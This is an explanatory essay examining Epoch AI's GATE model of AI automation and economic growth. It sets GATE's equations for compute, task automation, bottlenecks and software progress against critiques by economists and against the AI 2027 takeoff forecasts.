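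Training mainly determines which tasks AI can do, but running it with more compute can sometimes make up for too little training. A chess program finds better moves if it searches longer, and a language model can write many candidate solutions and pick the best. In GATE, using 100 times as much compute to run a task can replace a 10-fold increase in training compute. The planner can use up to 10^5 times the minimum running compute on a task, so AI can do tasks that would otherwise need up to 10^2.5 (about 316) times as much training compute.

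Epoch AI bases these values on work by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson (2023). They found that developers could save training compute by increasing running compute by two to six orders of magnitude, depending on the task, or cut running compute about tenfold by training for longer.

In GATE, more training therefore reduces the compute needed to run a difficult task. Golub questions this because AI companies generally charge the most per token (the unit of text they bill for) for their largest models. A larger model might still use less compute per task if it reached the answer more directly, and Golub wants Epoch AI to set out that argument with numbers. Prices may also be a poor guide to compute use, since companies may be using them to recover training costs.

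The economist Seth Benzell, who co-hosts the podcast behind *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, thinks GATE separates training from running really well. Greenblatt points out that the model leaves out a third use of compute, the experiments that AI researchers run, and believes that AI companies use more compute for those than for training or useful running. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's automated researchers use their compute for such experiments, whereas research in GATE needs only money.

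### From compute to tasks

GATE orders tasks from easiest to hardest to automate, without specifying what the tasks are. The share of tasks automated stays at its initial 10% until effective training compute reaches a threshold, then rises by the same amount with each further order of magnitude. It reaches 100% at the training requirement, T, which Epoch AI sets at 10^36.5 effective FLOP based on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra.

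The distance between the threshold and T is the FLOP gap. Epoch AI expresses it as a fraction, 0.55, of the distance between the largest training run at the start of the simulation and T. The largest run used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10^25.7, so at the default settings:

distance from the largest run to T = 36.5 − 25.7 = 10.8 orders of magnitude

FLOP gap = 0.55 × 10.8 = 5.9 orders of magnitude

threshold = 10^(36.5 − 5.9) = 10^30.6 effective FLOP

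The remaining 90% of tasks are spread evenly over those 5.9 orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in effective compute therefore lets AI do about another 15% of tasks, and each doubling adds slightly less than 5%.

The GATE paper gives the fraction as 0.55 in its table of defaults but 0.52 in the text below it. The figures above use 0.55, which matches the documentation and the paper's own derivation. Using 0.52 would make little difference. The first new automation would take about twice as much compute, and each tenfold increase in compute would automate another 16% of tasks.

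The paper also defines the start of the gap in two ways. In the automation function, the gap begins where the share first rises above 10%, but a formula in the appendix measures it from 20%. Under the appendix's definition, new automation would begin at about 10^29.8, and each order of magnitude would add about 13.5% of tasks.

Epoch AI admits it has only weak evidence for the fraction. Some studies suggest that AI could automate a substantial amount of work within a decade. On current trends, a decade would add five orders of magnitude of compute, which puts the threshold at about 10^30.5. Epoch AI considers values from 0.4 to 0.8 plausible. At 0.4, new automation starts much later, at about 10^32.2, but then proceeds faster, at 21% of tasks per order of magnitude.

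Benzell thinks the relationship between compute and automation is the essential question for a model like GATE, and that Epoch AI has barely justified the curve it uses. His co-host, the economist Andrey Fradkin, thinks effective compute rests on so many assumptions that he would have preferred to let the planner invest in it directly. Epoch AI says it chose a simple function to keep the model manageable, and that the framework would work with any other. This supports the model's design, but the dates GATE produces still depend on an untested curve.

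Benzell also had no idea where the initial 10% came from. According to the documentation, Epoch AI needed some automation at the start so that running compute would have economic value. By the 2000s, the world was spending about 0.1% of its output on compute, which in GATE's equations corresponds to automating 10% of tasks. Research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo on how automation changed the content of work between 1987 and 2017 gave a similar figure. Epoch AI therefore set the 10% to fit past spending rather than by counting the tasks that computers do.

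Extra running compute lowers the amount of training compute needed to reach each of these thresholds. With the factor of 316, the largest training run at the start is enough for tasks that would otherwise require about 10^28.2 FLOP. New automation begins with a training run of about 10^28.1 FLOP, and AI can do every task after a run of 10^34 FLOP.

### Digital workers

GATE calculates the number of digital workers on a task by dividing the running compute the planner assigns to it by the compute needed to match one human worker for a year. The minimum for one worker is

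10^(15 + 9 × i) FLOP a year

where i is the task's position on the scale from easiest (0) to hardest (1). The easiest task therefore needs 10^15 FLOP a year and the hardest needs 10^24, a billion times as much.

For the easiest task, Epoch AI used optical character recognition (reading printed or handwritten text), which was automated early. An early program needed about a million FLOP per character. At 20 characters a second, that is roughly 6 × 10^14 FLOP a year, which Epoch AI rounded up. For the hardest task, it used Joe Carlsmith's (2020) estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. It raised this by a factor of 10 to 100 because the brain is highly efficient. Either figure could be 100 times too high or too low.

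| Position of the task | Smallest training run that lets AI do it | Minimum running compute per digital worker | Chips for one digital worker, at the 2025 list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 10% | 10^28.1 FLOP | 10^15.9 FLOP a year | Less than 1 cent |
| 25% | 10^29.1 | 10^17.3 | 18 cents |
| 50% | 10^30.7 | 10^19.5 | $32 |
| 75% | 10^32.4 | 10^21.8 | $5,600 |
| 100% | 10^34 | 10^24 | $1 million |

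The planner could run more than a trillion digital workers on a task at the 10% mark if it used all of the initial 10^28 FLOP a year. The same compute would support only 10,000 workers on the hardest task, even if AI were fully trained to do it.

The minimum applies only when AI has had enough training to do the task without extra running compute. Otherwise, the running compute each digital worker needs rises with the square of the training shortfall. If the training run is ten times too small, each worker needs 100 times the minimum, rising to 100,000 times if the run is 316 times too small, the largest shortfall GATE allows.

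GATE reaches full automation when a training run of 10^34 FLOP first lets AI do the hardest task, but using AI for that task still takes an enormous amount of compute. One digital worker on it needs 10^29 FLOP a year, ten times all the compute available for running AI at the start of the model. If the planner had 10^34 FLOP a year to use on the task, it would get only 100,000 digital workers. Another tenfold increase in training compute would cut the compute each one needs by a factor of 100.

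This partly answers Greenblatt, who doubts that including running compute changes the model's results. The doubt is justified for the share of tasks AI can do, because the factor of 316 never changes. Epoch AI could have left it out, lowered T and the threshold by the same factor, and got the same curve. But including running compute does affect how much compute digital workers need on newly automated tasks, which is very high at first and falls as training continues.

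Epoch AI describes the growth in digital workers as turning labour into something that investment can accumulate, as a company accumulates machines. Golub disagrees. A digital worker is a running copy of a program that its user can switch off at any moment, and Golub thinks that software and the specialised equipment that runs it accumulate instead. The disagreement doesn't affect the equations, in which chips and software efficiency accumulate.

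### Why AI's abilities take years to grow

The planner can make rapid progress at first without buying anything. The largest training run at the start used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, only 0.5% of the 10^28 FLOP that GATE makes available for running AI each year. If the planner used all of that for training instead, it could increase the largest run about 200-fold in a year, almost reaching the 10^28.1 FLOP at which AI begins to do new tasks.

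Getting from there to 10^34 takes another six orders of magnitude, which can come only from more chips, better chips and better software. Software alone would not be enough, because Epoch AI caps total software improvement at a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude. The adjustment cost prevents the planner from closing the rest of the gap by buying enormous numbers of chips at once.

The planner still invests heavily from the beginning. Epoch AI explains in its launch post that most of the return comes later, when AI can do far more of the world's work, and that spending early makes that happen sooner.

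GATE omits some obstacles that could slow the process further. The GATE paper cites evidence that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. Even if software reached its cap, a run of 10^34 effective FLOP would require 10^30 physical FLOP, which is within that range. GATE also assumes that developers never run short of training data. Epoch AI acknowledges that this could make its automation dates too early, especially for tasks that AI can learn only through physical experiments.

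Effective compute has to grow four- to fivefold a year on average to cover six orders of magnitude by about 2034, when GATE reaches full automation at its median settings. This is very fast, but each year's growth lets AI do only about another 10% of tasks. A sudden tenfold improvement in software, which would be extraordinary at OpenBrain, would add just 15% of tasks.

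## Why GATE's output growth explodes

Although automation is gradual in GATE, world output starts to grow several times faster than usual long before AI can do every task. This happens because automation lets the social planner buy more labour, which normally grows only as fast as the population.

### Labour that investment can buy

GATE calculates world output with a standard formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

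output = A × labour^0.65 × capital^0.35

Capital, worth $450 trillion at the start of 2025, means buildings, machines and other equipment apart from computing hardware. A is general productivity, or how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, and stays constant in GATE. With these exponents, doubling capital alone raises output by 27%, doubling labour alone raises it by 57%, and doubling both doubles it.

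In an ordinary economy, people can save and build more machines, but they can't do much to increase the number of workers. GATE's human workforce of 3.6 billion grows by only 0.25% a year. As more machines are added, there are fewer people to operate each one, so each new machine adds less output than the last.

Digital workers remove this limit on any task that AI can do. GATE adds them to the people doing the same task, so a million digital workers count as much as a million people. The planner can get more of them by spending more on chips and research. Labour and capital can then grow together, and the extra output pays for more of both. Potlogea and Ho regard this as the main lesson of the research on explosive growth. Greenblatt thinks GATE is better than earlier takeoff models at capturing the cycle in which automation earns money that pays for more chip factories.

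### Working out the bottleneck

For most of the simulation, people still have to do some of the tasks, and those tasks hold back output. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol. Its strength depends on how GATE combines tasks into a single quantity of labour:

labour = [average over all tasks of (workers on the task)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The substitution parameter ρ (rho) is −0.65. A negative value makes tasks complements, so a shortage of one limits how much the economy gains from an abundance of the others. The limit tightens as ρ becomes more negative.

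Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for 30% of tasks. An enormous number raised to a negative power is almost zero, so those tasks add nothing to the average, and only the other 70% still matter. If everyone stays in their old task, the amount of labour becomes

0.7^(1/−0.65) = 1.7 times the original

If people instead leave the automated tasks and spread out over the rest, each remaining task has 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as many workers as before. That multiplies the result by another 1.43, for a total of about 2.5.

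| Tasks with unlimited AI labour | Labour if people stay put | Labour if people move | Output if people move and capital is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 30% | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 35 | 345 | 45 |
| 99% | 1,190 | 119,000 | 2,000 |

In a similar example from Epoch AI, ρ is −0.5 and unlimited labour on a third of tasks yields a 2.25-fold gain if no workers switch tasks, which matches the formula. This is the gain in labour, though Epoch AI describes it as a gain in total output. Output would rise about 1.7-fold if capital stayed the same.

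The gains become enormous as automation nears 100% because the whole human workforce moves into fewer and fewer tasks. When AI can do 99% of tasks, each remaining task has 100 times as many people as it started with. At 100%, no task depends on people, and labour is limited only by the number of digital workers.

GATE's starting economy already resembles the first row of the table, because AI can do 10% of tasks and these need very little compute. Labour reaches 1.9 times its starting level once AI can do 30% of tasks, and 4.4 times once it can do 50%. The gains in a simulation are even smaller, because the supply of digital workers is always limited.

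### From a larger workforce to explosive growth

The table gives levels of output, and growth depends on how quickly AI's share of tasks rises. With unlimited AI labour and no new capital, going from 20% of tasks to 30% in a year raises output by 25%, while going from 50% to 60% raises it by 45%. The later step raises output more because it automates a fifth of the tasks that people still do, compared with an eighth for the earlier step.

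The simulations by Potlogea and Ho show a similar pattern with somewhat lower growth, as expected when digital workers are limited. World output grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do about 30% of tasks. Explosive growth, above 30% a year, begins when AI can do between 50% and 70% of tasks.

Potlogea and Ho had expected the Baumol effect to hold growth back for longer. The effect is weak largely because people move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. Even if tasks could not substitute for one another, automating half of them would let twice as many people work on the other half, and effective labour would double.

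Potlogea and Ho call GATE's default result of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely and say the model is far too aggressive to be plausible. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20% that year at about one in a thousand. Even with the highest training requirement that the interactive version allows, Benzell got 10% growth in 2030. Fradkin narrowed the FLOP gap, but this delayed the surge by only a year. Benzell thinks a model like this should at least allow for the possibility of no takeoff.

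### Three ways to slow it down

Epoch AI built three optional add-ons to represent forces that might restrain growth. Potlogea and Ho switched them all on in a single run.

The R&D wedge represents research spillovers. A company that discovers a better algorithm or chip design captures only part of the benefit, because competitors and customers gain too. As a result, companies do less research than would be best for everyone. Potlogea and Ho set the wedge to 10, which makes the planner treat each dollar of research spending as if it were worth ten cents. Epoch AI suggests 8 as the default and considers values from 2 to 20.

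Epoch AI's paper and documentation describe the wedge differently. In the paper, the planner underestimates the return on research, but the actual return is unchanged. In the documentation, the wedge also lowers the actual return, which Epoch AI considers quite conservative. Either way, the wedge has a limited effect because GATE's exponent on research spending, λ, is only 0.14, so a tenth of the spending still produces 72% of the growth in efficiency.

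In the investor uncertainty add-on, Potlogea and Ho have the planner assign a 50% chance to automation stopping at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance to it reaching 100%. The possibility of the lower limit makes the planner invest more cautiously. In the simulation the lower limit is always false, and the planner discovers this as soon as AI passes 30%. The add-on therefore slows growth in the early years without limiting how much AI can eventually automate.

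The last add-on keeps everyone in the task they started in, even after AI can do it (the "people stay put" column of the table). Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 30% to 40% then increases output by only 17%, compared with 29% if people move.

Even with all three add-ons, world output grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, doubling about every six years, and growth becomes explosive around full automation. Potlogea and Ho compare the 12% with the fastest growth that East Asian economies achieved in the twentieth century. Those countries could grow quickly by adopting technology that richer countries already had, which the world as a whole cannot do.

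This run is less of a stress test than it seems, because it leaves ρ at −0.65. Epoch AI bases that value on a review by Knoblach and colleagues (2019), which found elasticities of substitution between 0.45 and 0.87 for the whole economy. These correspond to values of ρ from −1.22 to −0.15, with a midpoint of −0.69. But the review measured how easily an economy replaces labour with capital. Using its estimates to set ρ therefore assumes that tasks replace one another just as easily. Epoch AI lets users lower ρ as far as −5.

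The table below repeats the step from 30% to 40% of tasks for three values of ρ, again with unlimited AI labour and no new capital.

| ρ | Rise in output if people move | Rise in output if people stay put |
|---|---|---|
| −0.65 (default) | 29% | 17% |
| −1.22 (low end of the review) | 20% | 9% |
| −5 (lowest value allowed) | 13% | 2% |

Potlogea and Ho report that much stronger complementarity usually fails to prevent a surge in growth. The middle column is consistent with this, since even the lowest value leaves growth very fast. But if tasks are strong complements and people can't move between them, automating another tenth of the economy adds almost nothing until AI is close to doing everything. Both conditions are extreme, but the claim that bottlenecks barely matter depends on at least one of them being false.

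### What economists find missing

Benzell objects to using a single value of ρ for every pair of tasks. In GATE, trimming a hedge and driving a bus are exactly as substitutable as any other two tasks, and Benzell can't see how anyone would estimate that number. Most pairs of tasks may be easy to substitute, but a few that are not could hold back everything else. Benzell therefore advises users to choose a value that makes tasks strong complements.

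Golub praises GATE for taking bottlenecks seriously but worries that it holds ρ constant. AI might begin by doing routine work, which makes experienced staff more valuable, and later replace or supervise them. Golub thinks many of GATE's qualitative predictions could be fragile if ρ changed over time or differed widely across the economy.

Golub also points out that automation may create new tasks, such as taking part in trials of AI-developed drugs. GATE's list of tasks is fixed. If new human tasks kept AI's share of tasks from passing 80%, unlimited AI labour could still multiply the original labour supply about 60 times. After that, growth would again depend on the number of people. According to Epoch AI, a high enough limit on automation makes little difference to the results until AI reaches it. This is a reasonable defence of the surge, but it doesn't show that the surge would last.

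Physical work is a more immediate problem, because in GATE, AI can replace a miner or a cleaner without a robot. GATE also treats all ordinary capital as alike, so digital workers could use today's equipment as well as people do. Benzell thinks full automation would require replacing nearly all of that equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the world saves about 27% of its output, or roughly $30 trillion a year. At that rate, replacing even a third of the $450 trillion capital stock would take five years. Fradkin compares building robots to electrifying the world's cars, which is still far from complete.

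Organisations also need time to change how they work. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Fradkin refers to the productivity J-curve, described by economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Companies that adopt a major new technology first spend heavily on reorganising, and this spending hardly shows up in measured output. The gains may appear only five or ten years later. In GATE, by contrast, digital workers start contributing as soon as the planner assigns compute to a task.

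Some tasks may stay with people because the law requires it, and these would be as much of a bottleneck as tasks AI can't do. Epoch AI gives judges and lawyers as examples, and Fradkin mentions clinical trials. GATE has no setting for such laws, although its limit on automation could stand in for some of them.

GATE's use of a social planner also leaves out market power. A company with few competitors might keep its best AI to itself or charge high prices for it, so the economy would get fewer digital workers. Potlogea and Ho accept that GATE may therefore overstate the growth in labour. However, Golub notes that competition could also lead companies to invest more than the planner would, if the winner of a race expects to take most of the market.

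Benzell's last objection concerns saving, which the cycle of growth depends on. The planner decides how much the world saves by weighing consumption now against consumption later. In reality, automation would move income from workers to the owners of capital, and saving would depend on what those owners did with it. People who expected to be rich soon might also save less. Benzell would rather have users set the saving rate directly.

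### The technology that AI never invents

GATE also omits a source of faster growth by holding general productivity constant. In the model, AI supplies only labour and the research that makes AI itself cheaper. It never improves a factory's design, discovers a better material or invents a new product. Fradkin gives the example of a warehouse that uses AI to decide when to switch its heating on. This would make the warehouse more efficient without replacing anyone, but GATE doesn't include such gains.

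The omission may be large, because economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* agreed that faster scientific research was the way AI could add most to growth. But a number of them doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, which none has ever done. Some thought shortages of energy and chips, and the time it takes to build data centres, would limit how fast output could grow.

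Epoch AI left productivity fixed because the planner could otherwise have no well-defined best plan. If AI improved productivity and higher output paid for more AI, then for many settings each doubling of output would take less time than the one before, and consumption would head towards infinity within a finite time. Epoch AI thinks a model with this feedback would also need limits on energy, heat and raw materials to keep growth finite.

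### Moderate optimism

Epoch AI responds to its critics partly by pointing out that they disagree with one another. Economists tend to find GATE too aggressive, while some AI researchers find it too conservative because it leaves out a software intelligence explosion. Potlogea and Ho also worry that if they kept adding bottlenecks until the results looked normal, they would just be fitting the model to the answer they wanted.

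Robots, regulation and reorganisation would mostly delay the surge, while better technology would mostly make it larger once it began, so the errors that critics on each side point to need not cancel out. GATE's growth figures for the next few years are therefore much weaker evidence than its general finding that growth could speed up a great deal before AI can do everything. Adding a bottleneck isn't arbitrary if independent evidence supports it, as it does for the years companies take to reorganise.

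Potlogea and Ho call their conclusion moderate optimism. They think people should take explosive growth seriously without being confident that it will happen. They reject both the view that the chance of growth above 30% a year by the end of the century is less than 1% and the view that it is more than 99%. They are more puzzled by the confident sceptics, whom they consider dominant among economists. Daron Acemoglu, for example, expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years.

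That forecast covers a single decade, so it doesn't conflict with a moderate chance of explosive growth by 2100. GATE supports Potlogea and Ho against anyone who thinks such growth is practically impossible, because the mechanism needs only standard economics and AI that can eventually do nearly all work. GATE gives much less support to any particular date.

### After full automation

Growth should stop accelerating once AI can do every task, because there are no bottlenecks left to remove. From then on, labour grows roughly in step with effective compute, and investment produces both labour and capital. Economists call this AK growth, in which output is proportional to accumulated capital and effective compute, so reinvesting a constant share of output produces a constant growth rate.

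How high that plateau is depends on the return to investment. A standard rule from growth theory links it to the planner's preferences:

growth of consumption per person = (return on investment − 5%) ÷ 1.45

The planner values consumption 5% less for each year of delay, and 1.45 measures how reluctant the planner is to let consumption differ greatly between years. For steady growth of 30% a year, investment would have to return almost 50% a year.

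Limited land and natural resources could slow growth sooner. GATE has an optional input in fixed supply, but by default it has no effect on output. At its highest setting, an exponent of 0.3, doubling both labour and capital would raise output by only 62%. Benzell and Fradkin think even this setting understates the constraint, since scarce resources, such as beachfront property in Fradkin's example, may matter more as everything else becomes abundant.

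Compute eventually reaches GATE's caps. With the most efficient software and as much computing as the heat limit allows, the world would have about 2 × 10^42 effective FLOP a year. Even if every task needed as much compute as the hardest one, that would support 2 × 10^18 digital workers, more than 500 million for every person in today's workforce. Labour would then be fixed again, and growth would fade as each addition of capital raised output by less.

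## Can AI speed up software research without more money or chips?

The two models differ most over the input to software research, which is money in GATE and AI labour in AI 2027's takeoff forecast. Both build on versions of Jones's law, so we can put AI researchers into GATE's equation and work out what would follow.

### What research money buys in GATE

With its default values, GATE's version of the law for software is

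growth rate of efficiency = 0.0307 × efficiency^(−0.32) × spending^0.14 × room left

Efficiency starts at 1 and spending at $5 billion a year, which gives growth of 70% a year. The last term is the share of orders of magnitude still left before efficiency reaches its ceiling, as it is for chips.

Suppose the ceiling is 10,000 and software becomes ten times as efficient. Three of the four orders of magnitude remain, so the ceiling cuts the growth rate by a quarter. Research has also become harder, which cuts growth by a further 52%. On the original budget, software would then improve by 25% a year instead of 70%. To restore the 70% rate, the planner would have to spend about 1,500 times as much, or $7.5 trillion a year.

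Three of these values differ between the GATE paper's table of defaults and the text below it. The exponent on spending, λ, is 0.0625 in the table and 0.14 in the text. Starting spending is $5 billion in the table and $10 billion in the text, and the ceiling is 10^4 in the table and 10^5 in the text. The constant of 0.0307 is correct only with an exponent of 0.14 and starting spending of $5 billion, so Epoch AI evidently meant those values. The constant doesn't show which ceiling is correct.

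The 0.14 is the Stockfish exponent for research labour, 0.4, multiplied by 0.35, a factor for how much labour increases with spending. A tenfold budget buys only 2.2 times as much labour, which makes software improve 1.4 times as fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to speed up software progress 25-fold. To match that, GATE's planner would have to multiply spending by 25^(1/0.14), or about 10^10. The table shows the annual budget needed for this and two smaller speedups. The figures are calculated from GATE's published values, not by running the model. They compare rates of progress at the same level of efficiency, as AI 2027's progress multiplier does.

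| Speedup in software progress | Spending with λ = 0.14 (GATE's default) | With λ = 0.4 | With λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $700 billion | $28 billion | $10 billion |
| 5 times (superhuman coder) | $490 trillion | $280 billion | $25 billion |
| 25 times (SAR) | $48 million trillion | $16 trillion | $125 billion |

With GATE's default settings, a 25-fold speedup in software progress would cost about 440,000 times world output. Even spending all of world output on software research would make software improve only about four times as fast, a smaller speedup than Kokotajlo and Lifland expect from a superhuman coder.

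In the middle column, labour grows in proportion to spending, as it might if a lab could add researchers by running more copies of an AI, but researchers still duplicate each other's work. In the last column there is no duplication, and doubling the budget doubles the speed of progress. Most of the absurdly high cost in the first column therefore comes from the scarcity of human researchers, which automated research would end.

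Epoch AI chose total spending as the input to avoid tracking human and AI labour separately, and suggests that spending will become a more relevant measure as AI takes over research. This is reasonable, but it implies that the exponent should rise during the simulation, because a shortage of trained people doesn't limit spending on AI labour. Users can set the exponent as high as 1, but it stays fixed throughout the simulation. By default, even when AI can do nearly every job in GATE's economy, software spending still turns into progress by the same formula as in 2025. AI helps research only by making the world richer, which lets the planner spend more.

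### Putting AI researchers into the equation

AI 2027's fully automated lab has a 900-fold increase in research labour. With Epoch AI's exponent of 0.4 for labour, this would make software improve about 15 times as fast (900^0.4). Kokotajlo and Lifland's poll-based estimate, which leaves out AI's greater skill, is about 20 times, or about 10 after the reduction for lost diversity.

The two projects therefore roughly agree on what a huge increase in research labour would do. This agreement only weakly supports either figure, since nobody has multiplied a research team by 900, and a chess program may be a poor guide to AI research. But it shows that GATE's small response to spending doesn't come from a low estimate of what research labour can do.

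A one-off speedup is different from a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating. If software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Research labour then rises in step with efficiency, and Jones's law becomes

growth rate = constant × efficiency^(−φ) × efficiency^λ = constant × efficiency^(λ − φ)

Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes less time than the last only if λ is larger than φ.

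GATE's default for φ, 0.32, comes from the same research as the exponent on labour. Epoch AI took an estimate that λ/φ is about 1.25 for software in several fields, including computer vision and chess, and divided 0.4 by 1.25. The values from these sources meet the condition for accelerating progress, since λ − φ is 0.08. But Epoch AI then reduced λ to 0.14, which makes the difference negative. With that value, even if the budget grew as fast as software efficiency, each doubling would take 13% longer than the one before.

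An exponent of 0.08 is only just above zero, so each doubling would take about 5% less time than the last. The next table shows how long software would take to become 1,000 times as efficient if there were no ceiling and growth started at GATE's rate of 70% a year. The last column assumes AI has already made research 25 times as fast.

| Research labour after the start | Time for a 1,000-fold gain | Time after a 25-fold speedup |
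|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 36 years | 17 months |
| Rises in step with efficiency | 7.6 years | 4 months |

The initial jump matters more here than the acceleration. After a 25-fold speedup, software would improve very fast for a year or more even if the workforce never grew again. A lab could therefore have a fast takeoff without a true explosion if AI can deliver the 25-fold speedup and software has room to improve 1,000-fold.

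### How close the ceiling is

The ceiling matters because the acceleration is so slight. As software improves, the growing workforce raises the growth rate, but software also uses up some of the room below the ceiling. For growth to accelerate at all from the starting level, the first effect has to be larger:

λ − φ > 1 ÷ ln(ceiling)

With a ceiling of 10^4, the right-hand side is 0.109, and with 10^5 it is 0.087. Both are above 0.08, so growth would slow from the start whichever value Epoch AI intended. Growth could accelerate only if the ceiling were above about 270,000. Even at 10^8, the highest value GATE allows, growth would peak 9% above its starting rate.

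Epoch AI calls the ceiling highly speculative and considers values from 50 to 10^8. It offers three rough arguments, two of which suggest far more room for improvement than the default allows. One uses a theoretical minimum size for a neural network that fits its data well to estimate that developers could have trained a leading image-recognition system with about ten orders of magnitude less compute than they used. Another compares AI with the human brain, which does the equivalent of about 10^24 FLOP in the first 30 years of life, twelve orders of magnitude below Davidson's central estimate for training AI that could do everything a person can.

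The default is closest to the third argument, which is based on past progress. Algorithms have improved by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or four orders of magnitude since 2014, and Epoch AI thinks there is a better than even chance of another four. But an estimate of likely progress is a poor reason to expect progress to stop there. The arguments based on networks and the brain are about limits, though no practical method may be able to approach those limits.

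Whether the ceiling is 10^4 or 10^5 matters more for AI 2027. OpenBrain does research that would take humans 118 years. Research gets harder as it progresses, so human researchers who started at GATE's 70% a year and worked that long with no ceiling would improve software only about 30,000-fold, or 10^4.5. That exceeds the lower ceiling but not the higher one, although software would improve very slowly toward the end. The comparison is loose because Kokotajlo and Lifland also count new abilities, which a measure of efficiency can miss.

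### Whether labs run out of experiments

Extra copies of an AI researcher are much less useful if they have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu's condition for an intelligence explosion therefore depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a lab can replace compute with labour. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can eventually substitute for compute, but if it is below 1, a fixed supply of compute limits what researchers can achieve, however many there are.

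| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for a software intelligence explosion, in GATE's notation |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > φ |
| Exactly 1 | labour's share of research input × λ > φ |
| Below 1 | φ < 0 |

If 0.4 is the exponent for labour and compute growing together, the middle case requires labour's share to be more than 80%. A lab where compute accounted for a quarter of research input would not meet this condition. The last case requires each discovery to make the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because progress would then accelerate without limit even with a fixed number of human researchers.

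They estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from how four AI companies responded as wages rose relative to the price of compute. If a company buys much more compute per employee when compute becomes relatively cheap, compute and employees are probably good substitutes. Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58. Their second, which accounts for the growing size of AI systems, gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more experiments.

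The data can't show which of these results is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they concede that this could make the lower estimate badly wrong.

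The higher estimate is also uncertain. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, with a standard error of about 0.7, and calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89. The paper describes these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold for whether an explosion is possible.

Evidence from other industries suggests a moderate bottleneck. Davidson's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Epoch AI citing an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research. If labour and compute had the same elasticity there, and equal weight, unlimited labour would increase total research input only five- to sixfold. With Epoch AI's exponent of 0.4, software would improve at most about twice as fast. If doubling the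 input doubled the speed, software would improve at most five to six times as fast, still far below 25 times.

Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as the same, so their estimates don't show whether a lab short of chips could still speed up its research by choosing better experiments, as Kokotajlo and Lifland expect.

### A second forecast from the AI 2027 team

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) tests this possibility by modeling coding and research taste separately and including the compute that experiments need. In the model, faster coding soon stops helping much, because even a lab that could write any program instantly would still be short of compute to run it. Any lasting acceleration then has to come mainly from better research taste.

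AI Futures Project asks whether research taste alone could sustain an intelligence explosion once AI does all the research, if compute is fixed and coding brings no further gains. The answer depends on estimates of how much more the best researchers get out of an experiment than median ones, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, each doubling of the progress multiplier takes less time than the last.

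In the model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. The result is very uncertain, though. Doublings speed up in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% of all simulations they speed up at least as much as in the original takeoff forecast, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last.

These results are easier to compare with GATE's using the takeoff forecast's r, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. GATE's equivalent for software efficiency is the ratio λ/φ. AI Futures Project says the original forecast used r values of 2.77 and 1.56 in different places, both lower than the 4 implied by its five-year estimate. The revised model's median parameters give an r of about 0.8.

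| Model | r, or λ/φ | Time for each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | 1.56 to 2.77 | 22% to 36% shorter |
| GATE's estimate for research labour | 1.25 | 5% shorter |
| AI Futures Model, median case | 0.8 | 20% longer |
| GATE's default, if spending keeps pace with efficiency | 0.44 | 13% longer |

The comparison is approximate because the doublings are of software efficiency in GATE and of the progress multiplier in the other two. λ also affects the last column. A value of 1.25 would shorten each doubling by 13% if researchers never duplicated each other's work, but by much less at GATE's λ of 0.4.

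On this measure, the AI 2027 forecasters' revised median is less favourable to an explosion than the estimate Epoch AI used for research labour. The two projects therefore do not simply take opposite sides on whether software can sustain an explosion. Informed people consider values both above and below the threshold of 1 plausible, and small changes in hard-to-measure quantities can move a model from one side to the other.

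AI Futures Project attributes most of the change since AI 2027 to its estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The forecasters based this estimate on how quickly AI had passed from typical to top human performance on various measures, rather than on a guess about human research time. This is better evidence, but it assumes that research taste will improve the way easily measured skills have.

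The revised model still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the original median of about one year. (This is separate from the 38% of simulations in which doublings speed up.) In the revised model, the lab's compute keeps growing and better coding still helps a little, so AI can reach ASI without a self-sustaining explosion in taste. Growing compute also makes a stalled takeoff less likely than in the original forecast.

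Takeoff is also faster in simulations where AI advances early. Among those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have doublings that speed up more than in the original forecast. Kokotajlo isn't sure this link is right, and suspects a late takeoff could be extremely fast because so many chips would have accumulated by then.

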